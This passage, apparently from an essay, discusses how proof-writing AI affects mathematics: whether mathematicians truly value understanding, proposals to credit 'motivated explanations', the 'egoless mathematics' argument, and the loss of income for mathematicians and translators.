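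The classification can also serve as a warning. Many of the specialists who know its proof well are old, and some have spent decades writing a shorter version so that the knowledge would outlive them. If they died before anyone had learned the proof from them, and machines then explained it to people who could not check the explanation, mathematics would be caught in a mild form of the circle described in paragraph 38. Mathematicians are better placed than grid engineers, because their proofs remain in print and cities would not lose power while they relearned them.

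Critics have also questioned whether mathematicians ever valued understanding as much as they now say. Juhász observes that the profession has given its prizes for solving old problems, and that talk of problems as mere "proxies" spread once AI could solve them. The idea that understanding is the goal is older. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, opens with a remark by William Thurston, who died in 2012, that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves, but the profession rarely rewarded clarity. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose reply to the medallists appeared beside Nguyen's, agrees with them about understanding but points out that departments count papers and citations. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, denies that the community has nurtured its students and ideas as carefully as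 the medallists claim.

One remedy would be to reward what mathematicians say they value. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes academic credit for "motivated explanations", presumably ones that show how a person could have arrived at an idea. He hopes this would also persuade outsiders that proof machines have not made mathematicians obsolete. The proposal is good for teaching, but it may not work for long as an argument against obsolescence, because machines may come to write the best explanations too. Juhász expects that they might soon be good at building theories. Anyone who argues that people matter because machines cannot yet do some task will have to find a new task each time the machines improve.

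*Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era* (Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue, 2026) avoids this trap by asking what gives mathematical work its worth. It suggests that if mathematicians cannot separate that worth from producing results and demonstrating ability, the fault may lie in how they think of the work. The Go champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that even the best human player now faced an opponent nobody could defeat. He seems to have needed to be the best, but other professionals kept playing, evidently for other reasons. The paper's position is close to the Commission's second paragraph, without the theology, because neither bases worth on performance alone.

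That may console a mathematician, but it won't provide her with an income. A university can agree that she loses no dignity when a machine proves her theorem, and that nobody can understand the proof on her behalf, and still decide not to replace her when she retires. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the fear that there will be "no more math in 50 years" unless the field adapts. The translator lost her job sooner, and fewer people wrote about it. In paragraph 164, the Commission asks Christians for "generous involvement" with people the powerful no longer need. This gives a reason to look after both women but not yet to employ them.
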